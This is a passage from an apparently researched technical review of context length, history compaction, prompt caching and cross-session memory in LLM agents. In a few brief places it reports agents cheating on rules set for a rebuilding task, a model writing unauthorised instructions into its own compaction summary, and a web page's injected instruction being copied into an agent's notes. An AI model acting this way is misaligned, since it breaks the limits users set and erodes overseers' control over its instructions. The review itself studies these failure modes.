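The most serious objection to Du and colleagues is that hiding the filler can itself lower accuracy. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of neutral text from the Qwen model, its accuracy fell to about 50%, although the same text did no harm when the model could see it. The likely reason is that hidden tokens still use up position numbers, which leaves a gap between the facts and the question of a kind the model never encountered in training.

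Blank spaces may also be unnatural input for a model. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the Qwen model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of spaces. Du and colleagues chose spaces to minimise distraction, but thousands in a row seem to disrupt a small model much more than ordinary words do.

Liu's figures also partly reflect ambiguity in the test, because when the context gives the river two codes, the model has no way to tell which is right. At 32,000 tokens, the context contained about 50 rival codes on average. Liu divides the probability the model gave the right code in the short context by the probability it gives in the long one, and defines loss as the natural logarithm of that ratio. A perfect reader that gave every code an equal probability would have a loss of about ln 51.5 ≈ 3.9, and the Qwen model's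 median loss was 4.76, so ambiguity accounts for most of it. With only one rival, in contexts of about 2,000 tokens, an even split would give a loss of 0.69. The model's loss was 1.37, so it also did worse than ambiguity alone would explain.

Sentences of the same form did little harm when none of them contained a rival code. Accuracy stayed at 97% or above in such contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Liu couldn't test this at greater lengths, because every context of 4,000 tokens or more happened to contain at least one rival code. Chroma's distractors are better evidence that similar text can lower accuracy, since a careful reader could tell them from the right answer.

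Both papers may be partly right, because they tested different abilities. Liu's task requires finding one fact, while Du and colleagues required models to reason from facts. Liu accepts that length may harm reasoning, and didn't test visible neutral text on the knowledge questions beyond about 4,000 tokens. The retrieval results come from one artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those that run most coding agents.

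Even if neutral text is harmless, an agent's history contains little of it. After the agent edits a file, the context may contain both the old version and the new one. Test output from before the edit also stays in the context, and it is often almost identical to the output from after it. Longer contexts therefore tend to contain more outdated text that resembles the current text, and an agent that gets worse over a long session may be confusing the two.

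### Longer tasks, more steps

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail, including several on long tasks. One of its sources is a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, which timed human experts on the same tasks it gave to models. The best models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than about four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. The length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every seven months, so these figures are long out of date. They also don't show what caused the failures, because tasks that take people longer usually involve more steps, are harder in other ways and produce more history.

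Another 2025 study in the review better isolates the effect of a longer history because it kept the tasks the same. Web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions, even though the information they needed was still in the context. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, the agents failed mainly because they lost track of the original goal and got stuck in loops, and less because they couldn't find information. In a third study, coding agents reread files and repeated failed tool calls.

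These behaviours can reinforce themselves. A failed call adds an error message to the history, repeating the call adds a nearly identical entry, and the goal becomes a smaller part of the model's input. This plausibly explains how the number of steps and the amount of competing text combine, but none of these studies varied one while keeping the other fixed.

### The strongest models of late 2026

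MRCR and GraphWalks both test long contexts but make different demands on the model. In MRCR, a user makes several very similar requests during a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The version with eight similar requests therefore tests how well the model handles competing text as well as length. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between items with meaningless names. In its breadth-first search task, the model starts from one item and follows the links outwards, so each step depends on the previous one.

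OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported MRCR scores for two of the company's models in September 2026. The GraphWalks scores, as given by Agentpedia, come from a report Anthropic published in June. They are out of 100 and take account of both missing and wrong items.

| Test | Model | Shorter context | Longer context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 8 requests (256,000–512,000 tokens; 512,000–1 million) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | −17.7 |
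| MRCR, 8 requests (same lengths) | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | −3.7 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first (256,000 tokens; 1 million) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | −17.8 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first (same lengths) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | −11.7 |

MRCR scores rose quickly. Earlier in 2026, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, GPT-5.4 scored 36% at a million tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%. Companies may have run the test differently, but the rise from 36% to 96.3% among OpenAI's models is too large for such differences to explain much of it. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts.

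The best model lost very little accuracy at finding a passage among near copies, even in contexts approaching a million tokens. This is a best case, because OpenAI ran the test itself and reported each model's score at whichever level of reasoning effort scored highest. A user who chooses lower reasoning effort or a smaller model could still see a substantial decline.

The GraphWalks decline is larger but harder to interpret because, as Chroma points out, a longer context also contains a larger graph, which makes the task harder. GraphWalks also has a one-step task, finding the items that link directly to a given one. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on this task, 18 points more than on the breadth-first search. Since the context length was the same, the model's remaining difficulty seems to come mostly from following a chain of links across a large graph. This is one model on one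 artificial test, but the result is consistent with errors accumulating over many steps.

Neither test involves using tools over hours of work. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks" and improves its work by using its own notes. That would be more relevant to agents than either score, but a product announcement is weak evidence. Millions of tokens also don't fit in the model's window of 1 million, so the result would depend on how the harness shortened or stored the history as well as on the model. By September, Anthropic had changed what it measured. The only benchmark listed under long context in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is ProgramBench, which the company also uses to test teams of agents.

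The best models no longer show most of the decline in simple lookup that researchers saw between 2023 and 2025, at least on the benchmarks their developers report. Performance still declines on tasks with many dependent steps, and nobody has yet shown how much of a working agent's decline comes from its context. A direct test would start a current agent on the same task with histories of different lengths, some neutral and some full of outdated versions, and compare the pass rates.

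### Shorten, reorder or remove contradictions

If the number of tokens is the problem, the remedy is to shorten the context. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant facts and then answer from the recitation alone. On arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long collections of documents. The method works only when the model can find all the relevant facts, and it would presumably help the newest models less, because they lose less accuracy in long contexts.

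For a strong model, cost may be a better reason than performance to shorten the context. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts up to 922,000 input tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, which doubles for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. Without caching, a call with 270,000 input tokens costs $2.16 and one with 280,000 costs $4.48. An agent that makes hundreds of calls just above the threshold would cost about twice as much as one that stays just below it, even if both do equally good work.

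The case for reordering the context is weaker. Chroma found that a needle's position had no effect on whether models found it, and Du and colleagues still saw large losses when the facts were right next to the question. The experiment with the reversed list of accounts showed that order matters when an agent chooses between items in a list, but that is a different task from finding a fact. Still, repeating the goal near the end of the context takes few tokens, and it addresses the failure that Albayaydh and colleagues describe, in which agents forget what they were doing. A harness should add the reminder at the end and leave the earlier text where it is, because moving earlier text prevents the provider from reusing its cached computation from that point on.

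Removing contradictions is probably the most valuable of the three for an agent, although the direct evidence comes from small models. If a context gives two values for the same setting and no way to choose between them, even a better model has to look elsewhere for the answer. If the context identifies the current value, the MRCR scores suggest that a strong model can usually pick it out, even among very similar passages. So a team that can't delete an old instruction or test result can at least mark it as out of date. The same applies to notes saved from earlier sessions, which can become wrong when the code changes.

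These changes make individual steps more reliable only if the context was causing the errors. An agent with a 1% error rate per step also needs a way to catch its mistakes, such as running a test after each change. If testing let the agent catch and correct half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%. The agent may also need the record of earlier failures to avoid repeating them, so a harness that deletes old text to save tokens can remove information the next step depends on.

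## How should an agent's history be shortened during a task?

A harness that shortens an agent's history has to choose what to remove before anyone knows what the agent will need next. In a very long session, the harness must shorten the history to keep it within the context window. In shorter sessions, it does so to reduce cost and the risk that old text will mislead the agent.

### Five methods

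Suppose a coding agent has spent 40 turns on a bug. The user told it at the start not to touch the database code. It read a settings file in turn 3, and in turn 12 it tried a fix that broke the tests.

The crudest method is to keep only the latest few tool calls, perhaps five. Before each call to the model, the harness deletes the older ones and their results. The agent loses the settings and any sign that it read them. It also loses the record of the failed fix, so it may try that fix again.

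Observation masking removes less. The harness replaces each old result with a short placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and calls. The agent can still see that it tried the fix in turn 12, and its reasoning in turn 13 probably mentions that the tests failed. It has to reopen the file to see the settings again. The history still grows, but more slowly, because each turn's reasoning and call stay in it.

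With compaction, when the history reaches a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the context window, the harness has a model summarise the work so far. It then starts a fresh context with the system prompt and the summary. Some harnesses also keep the last few turns word for word. Compaction can keep a session going indefinitely, but the summary becomes the only record in context of the turns it replaces. If it omits the instruction about the database, the agent may have no other copy.

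A harness can also save a long result to disk and put only the file's location in the context, so the agent can open or search the file later. The full result remains available, but the agent has to recognise that the file contains something it needs.

The last method gives a subtask to a subagent with its own context. The main agent writes a description, such as "find every function that reads the settings", and the harness starts the subagent with that description and an empty history. The subagent might read twenty files and reply with one paragraph. Only the description and the paragraph enter the main agent's history. The subagent doesn't receive anything from that history that the description left out, and the main agent receives the reply without the evidence behind it.

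### An experiment with hotel bills

*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of an agent's history on a routine office task. The Microsoft researchers had an agent running GPT-5 enter hotel bills into the company's business software. Each bill had 4 to 23 items, and the agent had to create a line for each one, with the right category and amount, until the unallocated balance was $0.00. A second model played the user and answered the agent's questions.

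Every tool result contained a snapshot of the whole form, 500 to 3,000 tokens long, so the history filled up with old snapshots. One version of the agent received all of them. The other two used this procedure before each call:

1. Count the tool results in the history.
2. If there are more than five, remove the oldest until five remain, along with the calls that produced them.
3. In the third version only, have a model summarise the three most recently removed messages, and insert the summary where the removed text began.

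The researchers ran 50 bills five times with each version.

| History | Bills completed | Tokens per 50 bills | Hours per 50 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 |
| Last five tool calls and a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 |

With the full history, 34 of the 73 failed runs went wrong because the agent relied on an outdated snapshot. In one, it added a room charge that was already on the form. With only the last five calls, outdated snapshots caused six failures, but the number of runs in which the agent stopped too early rose from nine to 18, apparently because it had lost track of the remaining balance. Adding the summary reduced early stops to three.

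The benefit of adding a summary is well supported, but that of dropping old calls is less certain. Completion rates varied a lot between runs when the agent kept only the last five calls, and the 8-point gain is slightly less than twice its standard error.

Lodha and colleagues also varied the number of calls they kept. Without a summary, the agent completed 74.0% of bills with three calls and 80.0% with ten. The effect of the summary is hard to explain, because ten full calls include everything in the three messages it covers, yet the agent did much better with five calls and the summary. One possible explanation is that earlier summaries stay in the history and build up into a list of the lines already entered. Summarising all the removed text instead of only three messages raised completion only to 92.0%.

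A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had less room to improve because it already completed 88.0% of the bills with the full history. It completed 92.0% with only the last five calls and 94.5% with those calls plus a summary. Keeping only the last five calls cut its token use by 39%, but the benchmark took 10.7 hours instead of 6.2. The researchers don't explain the slowdown. Losing the benefit of prefix caching could have contributed, although GPT-5 became much faster after the same change.

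### When a shorter history made things worse

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that shortening the history hurt performance. Nine models carried out sequences of 2 to 32 dependent instructions. The tasks were updating several account balances and then reporting one, following a variable through a series of assignments, and making a series of edits to a short text. Each model completed the tasks once with its full history and once with only the most recent turns and a record of the current state carried forward from earlier turns.

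Mittal measured the decline in success on a logit scale, where the logit of a success rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the logit by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one, so the odds of success fell by about 36% and 50% respectively. At these rates, a model that succeeds 90% of the time at two steps would, after four doublings to 32 steps, succeed about 61% of the time with the full history and 36% with the shortened one.

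A third version put all the instructions in a single message. Success started lower but declined at about the same rate as with the full history (−0.40). Mittal concludes that agents fail because of the number of steps rather than the length of the context, and warns that truncating the history to save money is likely to backfire.

That warning goes further than the evidence. The comparison used synthetic tasks and left out a more realistic task from the same study, in which models called tools. The commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by 2026. A history of 32 short instructions is also short, so there was probably little context rot for truncation to reduce.

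### Where else the information exists

The two experiments also removed different kinds of information. In the hotel task, the software stored every line the agent had entered, and each new tool result showed the current form, so old snapshots were outdated and replaceable. In Mittal's tasks, the balances existed only in the conversation, so if the record carried forward contained a mistake, the model could no longer check it against the original instructions.

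Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this explanation more directly in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped one successful run of each 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the compressed version.

On coding tasks, compaction did less harm the later it happened. The agent finished 64.0% of tasks after compaction at the 25% point and 86.1% at the 75% point. On web research tasks, the completion rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6% between the same two points. A coding agent's progress is saved in the repository, whereas most of what a research agent has found exists only in its history.

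The researchers checked this by giving the coding agent no history. At the 75% point, it finished 71.9% of the tasks when it started from the partly edited code, but only 15.6% when it started from the original code. The partly edited code therefore preserved most of the agent's progress, and adding the compressed history raised the completion rate to 86.1%. At the 25% point, the compressed history didn't help, as the agent finished 66.7% of the tasks without it and 64.0% with it.

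Overall, agents finished 56.7% of the tasks after compaction, and 68.5% when Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models, had compressed the history. These figures probably overstate the harm compaction does in practice. The researchers chose tasks the agent had always solved, and some of those would fail on another attempt even with the full history. The agent also had no more actions than the original run had left, so it couldn't recover lost information by looking it up again. The coding histories were short, with whole runs averaging 8,800 tokens, so a tenth of a history is only a few hundred tokens. Real harnesses usually compact far longer histories and can keep much longer summaries.

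The failures fell into two groups. When the compressed history left something out, agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions. When it presented a tentative finding as settled, they tended to stop early with a wrong answer. Longer sessions would help with omissions but would do little for the second group, because those agents stop before using the extra time.

### Masking or summarising?

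Masking suits coding agents because most of their history is tool output. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. They compared masking with summarisation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per task. The masking version kept the last ten tool results. The summarisation version summarised 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten turns in full. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

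| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

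For most of the models, both methods cut the cost by roughly half and made little difference to the number of tasks solved. But Gemini with reasoning solved significantly fewer tasks with either method, and the drop was more than twice as large with summaries as with masking.

Summaries were rarely cheaper than masking, even though they shorten the history more. One reason is that a model has to write them, which accounted for up to 7% of the cost. Agents also worked for longer with summaries. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. If so, some of the extra turns went to attempts that would have failed anyway.

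Masking and summarisation can also be combined, by masking old results from the start and summarising only after 43 turns have built up. On 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarisation alone. But masking did badly in another harness, OpenHands, when it kept the last ten results, and matched summarisation only when it kept 58. OpenHands leaves failed attempts at a command in the history, so ten turns there may contain much less useful information.

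Newer models seem to handle compaction better, at least on tasks where the work is saved on disk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for hours on reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small models. Compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4's history was then compacted more than a dozen times per run. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or later.

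Salle and colleagues found no method that did better than having the agent summarise its own work. Adding masking made little difference. Saving the complete history to a file before each compaction didn't help either, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with it. When a small Claude model wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6 did about as well as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The study used two runs per task and only three papers, so its results can rule out large benefits but not small ones.

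Removing tool results can still make sense in other kinds of work. Salle and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that clearing old results improved search agents' performance on its internal evaluation by 29%.

### The instructions a summary leaves out

A benchmark score may not show what compaction removes. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules, stated only in the first message: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that disappears doesn't come back. This happened even though the harness gave explicit instructions to include the user's constraints.

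Models differed widely. Summaries by Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

The researchers also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing, for example, that it must not change the database code.

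An agent that loses a rule from its context won't necessarily break it. In the program-rebuilding runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain why they started. But a user who limits what an agent may change has good reason to want that limit to stay in the context.

A harness can avoid the problem by keeping the user's messages word for word when it compacts the rest of the history. Both methods that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested kept the original request this way. User messages are usually a tiny part of the history, so keeping them takes up little of the context window.

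### Prefix caching

Shortening a history means the harness sends fewer tokens, but it can still raise the bill. A transformer's attention layers compute two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use when they attend to it. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the provider can cache them and reuse them up to the first token that changes. OpenAI warns developers that summarising, compacting or truncating a conversation can reset the cache for this reason.

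Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the session lasts 50 turns. The system prompt is the same in every version, so the example leaves it out. With the full history, the harness sends

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

With only the last five turns, it sends

2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 46 × 5) = 480,000 tokens

Without caching, the window would cost less than a fifth as much as the full history. But only 100,000 tokens of the full history are new, and caching discounts the other 2,450,000. If those cost a tenth of the normal price, the full history costs as much as 345,000 ordinary tokens. Caching saves almost nothing on the window, because its first turn changes on every call.

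Real prices also include a charge for storing tokens in the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it as 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes of storage, or twice the normal price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price for at least 30 minutes on its recent models. The discount for reusing tokens has grown on several of the newest models. The table applies current prices to the example, with figures for Gemini and Grok from Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*. For comparison, the five-turn window costs 480,000 without caching.

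| Model | Price of a reused token | Price of a newly stored token | Cost of full history, in ordinary input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 370,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.05 | 1.25 | 248,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 0.05 | 1 | 223,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.025 | 1.25 | 186,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.25 | 1 | 713,000 |

For most of these models, the full history is cheaper than the window. But the reused part grows with every turn, and at the prices for Opus 5.5, the window would become cheaper overall after about 150 turns. The calculation assumes that each call arrives before the cache expires. If the agent runs a 20-minute test suite, a five-minute cache will expire before the suite finishes, and the whole history will have to be paid for again.

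Masking has the same drawback as the window if the harness does it on every turn. If the harness keeps the last ten results, each call from the eleventh turn on replaces one more old result with a placeholder, and the provider must reprocess the ten turns after it, which hold 20,000 tokens. Over the remaining 40 calls, that comes to 800,000 tokens at full price, more than twice the cost of the full history on Opus 5. The savings that Lindenbauer and colleagues measured in 2025 may therefore not carry over to a harness that uses today's caches well.

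A harness can avoid most of this cost by changing the history rarely and in bulk. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that cleared old results only when this would free at least 20,000 tokens. Compaction is also infrequent. In the example, one compaction halfway through would reduce the cost on Opus 5 from 370,000 to about 267,000, assuming a 2,000-token summary and an output price five times the input price. The saving depends on the agent itself writing the summary at the end of its existing history, because it can then read that history from the cache. A separate summarising model would have to process the history from scratch.

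Files and subagents keep bulky text out of the main history from the start, so the harness doesn't have to remove it later and invalidate the cache.

### Keeping only the current version of a file

In *CORVUS*, Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tackled the outdated file copies that build up in a coding agent's history. They found that 26% of file reads by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 were of files it had already read, and each read added another copy.

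Their system, CORVUS, separates the record of opening a file from the file's contents. When the agent opens a file, the history gets only a short marker, and the harness adds the file to a list. Before every call, the harness reads every listed file from disk and puts the current contents at the end of the context. The context therefore never contains more than one copy of a listed file, and that copy is up to date even if a person has edited the file in the meantime.

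Across four models and 573 tasks, agents with CORVUS used 9% to 50% fewer input tokens and took 5% to 37% fewer turns. Pass rates changed by −1.2 to +1.4 percentage points, which is well within the noise. Sonnet 4.5 benefited most. On one benchmark, it took 28 turns per task instead of 45, and the average cost fell from $5.27 to $2.62.

Those dollar figures match Anthropic's list prices without caching. With caching, the ordinary agent would have been much cheaper. CORVUS would gain less, because every new turn moves the file contents to a later position and the provider has to process them again. The saving with caching is therefore probably less than half, although the agent would still need fewer turns with CORVUS.

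Zheng and colleagues also combined CORVUS with other methods. Summaries alone increased Sonnet 4.5's turns per task from 41.5 to 53.5, much as Lindenbauer and colleagues had found with other models. Adding CORVUS reduced the number to 29.6. This suggests that after a summary, the agent spends some of the extra turns rereading files whose contents the summary removed.

### Models that manage their own context

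In all the methods so far except subagents, fixed rules in the harness determine what to remove and when. Researchers have also tried leaving these decisions to the model. *Context-Folding*, from 2025, lets a model branch off to work on a subtask and replaces the branch with a summary when it returns. *AgentFold*, from the same year, trains a model to condense its latest step or merge several earlier steps into one. Recursive Language Models keep a long input outside the context, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the input and can call itself on parts of it.

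Salle and colleagues cite a result that shows when this last approach should help. A GPT-5 agent that relied on compaction scored 70.5 on a research benchmark where each answer depends on a few documents, but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of the input. No short summary could contain what the second task requires. With Recursive Language Models, however, whatever the model retrieves still goes into its ordinary history, which keeps growing.

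In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the model complete control of its context. The harness copies the context into a file and tells the model where the file is. The model can edit the file with ordinary commands, and its next call uses the edited version. One model wrote a small function to shorten old search results and used it 37 times in a single run. Another kept a scoreboard of its subagents' progress and updated it 163 times, while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

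The computation figures here include the work of reprocessing everything after an edit. With no extra training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered 59.4% of the questions on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark. That was 11.4% better in relative terms than the best alternative, automatic summaries, and took 21.5% less computation. On one coding benchmark, it matched summaries with about 30% less computation. On ten tasks that each allowed up to 12 hours to improve a repository, the same model scored 44.6 instead of 42.3 and used 59% less computation.

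These comparisons mostly used a limit of 32,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can take in. A harness that compacts at 32,000 tokens must compact constantly, which gives the alternative methods an advantage. The results are good evidence for small windows and long tasks, but weaker evidence for an agent with a million-token window.

Subagents did not improve scores on the repository tasks in this study. The Qwen model scored 44.2 with up to five subagents and 44.6 without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.4 with them and 51.0 without. Splitting up the work may help more when the parts are independent, as in a broad search, but each of these tasks involved a single repository.

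Training made a larger difference than the choice of method. Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Before training, the model answered 28.8% of the research questions when it edited its own context and 34.7% when it used automatic summaries. After training, the two versions were almost equal, at 42.5% and 42.1%. The version that edited its own context used 39% less computation per question.

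Training a model to compact well is hard because the reward comes at the end of the task. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the effect of one summary depends on many later actions, and perhaps on later summaries too, so the final result is weak evidence of whether that summary was good. A model that has learned to work without compaction may also struggle when a harness introduces it. In *CompactionRL* (2026), one model trained without compaction solved 52.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without it, and 48.2% when the harness compacted its history. With a different model and a larger context budget, compaction raised the score from 58.3% to 62.5%.

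Control over the context also gives a model a way to change its own instructions. Shao and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from OpenAI in which a model wrote unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summary that then affected its work. A malicious web page could also cause the model to copy an instruction into its notes. The instruction would then stay in the context after the harness removed the page.

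## What do memories from earlier sessions do to later ones?

A compaction summary helps an agent finish its current task. Memory carries text into later sessions, when the code may have changed and the user may want something different.

### How a note gets from one session to the next

Suppose a user tells a coding agent on Monday that the project's tests need a running database. By Thursday, that remark can be back in the agent's context:

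1. A model writes a note, such as "start the database before running the tests", during the session or after it.
2. The harness stores the note outside the context window, in a file or a database.
3. When a new session begins, the harness or the model selects the notes that seem relevant.
4. The harness inserts those notes into the context, often in the system prompt.

Let Mᵢ be the stored memory before session i, xᵢ the task and yᵢ the record of what the agent did. The memory for the next session is

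Mᵢ₊₁ = update(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

and the next context includes select(Mᵢ₊₁, xᵢ₊₁). One session's output becomes part of another's input, so a mistake in a note can keep coming back until something removes it.

A memory can hold facts ("the tests need a database"), records of past runs (the commands the agent tried and their results) or lessons from those runs ("check that services are running before debugging a failed test"). *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls these semantic, episodic and procedural memory.

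Many systems select notes automatically. An embedding model turns each note and the new task into vectors, and the harness picks the notes whose vectors are closest to the task's. This finds notes on a similar subject, but it doesn't check whether they are true or up to date. Alternatively, the agent can search the notes itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model create, read, edit and delete files that persist across sessions, while the developer controls where they are stored. The agent can then follow up what it finds, but searching uses up turns, and the agent may not do it at all.

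*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) supports the second approach. An agent that ran repeated keyword searches over unedited chat logs averaged 58.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for the best system that first reorganised the logs into a structured memory. However, these benchmarks test question answering about past conversations, and finding a fact is only part of using it in a task.

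### The same agent with one extra note

One task in *VibeMemBench* (2026) is to fix a bug in aiohttp, a Python library for web requests. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed it in all four runs without memory. The researchers then put a record of an earlier task into the agent's context, leaving the model, the harness and the code unchanged.

The agent failed all four runs when it had a 334-line record from a memory system called A-MEM. Most of the record was a bug report for another issue, with steps to reproduce it. Without the record, the agent had correctly concentrated on how the library upgrades a connection. With it, the agent went to an error-handling block in a different file, which the record discussed. The agent again succeeded in all four runs when it had a one-line record from another system, Mem0.

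This is an extreme case chosen from many, but it shows that one irrelevant record can redirect an agent that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Lessons that a model writes for itself

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had models keep a document of useful methods while working through a series of questions. The same model that answered the questions also rewrote the document, before or after each answer depending on the version. It did this under separate instructions and without being told which answers were right.

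The best-known result comes from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with an ordinary prompt and 99% with the cheatsheet. Early on, it wrote a Python program that tried every combination, then saved and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%.

The cheatsheet prompt also contained better instructions, including advice on writing code, so the ordinary prompt is not a fair comparison. Suzgun and colleagues therefore tested the new instructions with an empty cheatsheet. They also tested a version that pasted in similar past questions and answers unedited. The last column below shows results for the cheatsheet version that retrieves similar past answers before updating the document.

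| Test and model | Ordinary prompt | Empty cheatsheet | Unedited past answers | Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 99.0% |
| Completing equations, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| AIME maths exams 2020–24, Claude | 6.7% | 30.1% | 39.1% | 40.6% |
| GPQA Diamond science, Claude | 59.6% | 60.1% | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| MMLU-Pro engineering, GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 51.2% |

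On the maths exams, Claude gained 34 points, 23 of them from the instructions alone. Editing the past answers added only 1.5 points, or two questions. In the Game of 24, keeping past answers in memory unedited made GPT-4o slightly worse, probably because most of its early answers were wrong. Curating the memory helped most when one method would solve every puzzle and the model identified it.

In a separate test on 30 maths questions, Claude scored 26.7% with the full history in the prompt, 36.7% with the empty cheatsheet, and 50.0% with a version that only accumulated lessons. The last two scores differ by four questions.

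*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to agents. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the details. An embedding search then finds the lessons most relevant to the next task, and the harness adds them to the system prompt.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 40.5% of the time without memory, 42.1% with records of past runs, 44.1% with routines extracted from successful runs, and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank also raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. All three models needed fewer steps with ReasoningBank.

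Some of the benefit came from lessons drawn from failures. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. When Ouyang and colleagues added failed runs to the system that stored routines, its score fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

The two Gemini models also scored 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified with ReasoningBank. Scores on that benchmark can differ by about as much between identical runs, so the coding gains are less certain than the gains on web tasks, which appeared in three models.

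### Memory systems against simpler methods

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on linked tasks, where each session depends on earlier ones. For example, an agent buys a camera in one session and has to choose a compatible lens in the next. GPT-5-mini's average success across five kinds of task was 16% with the full history of earlier sessions, 17% with keyword search over that history and 20% with embedding search. With five dedicated memory systems, it was 12% to 14%. The memory systems also took longer, averaging 99 to 133 seconds per session compared with 74 for the full history.

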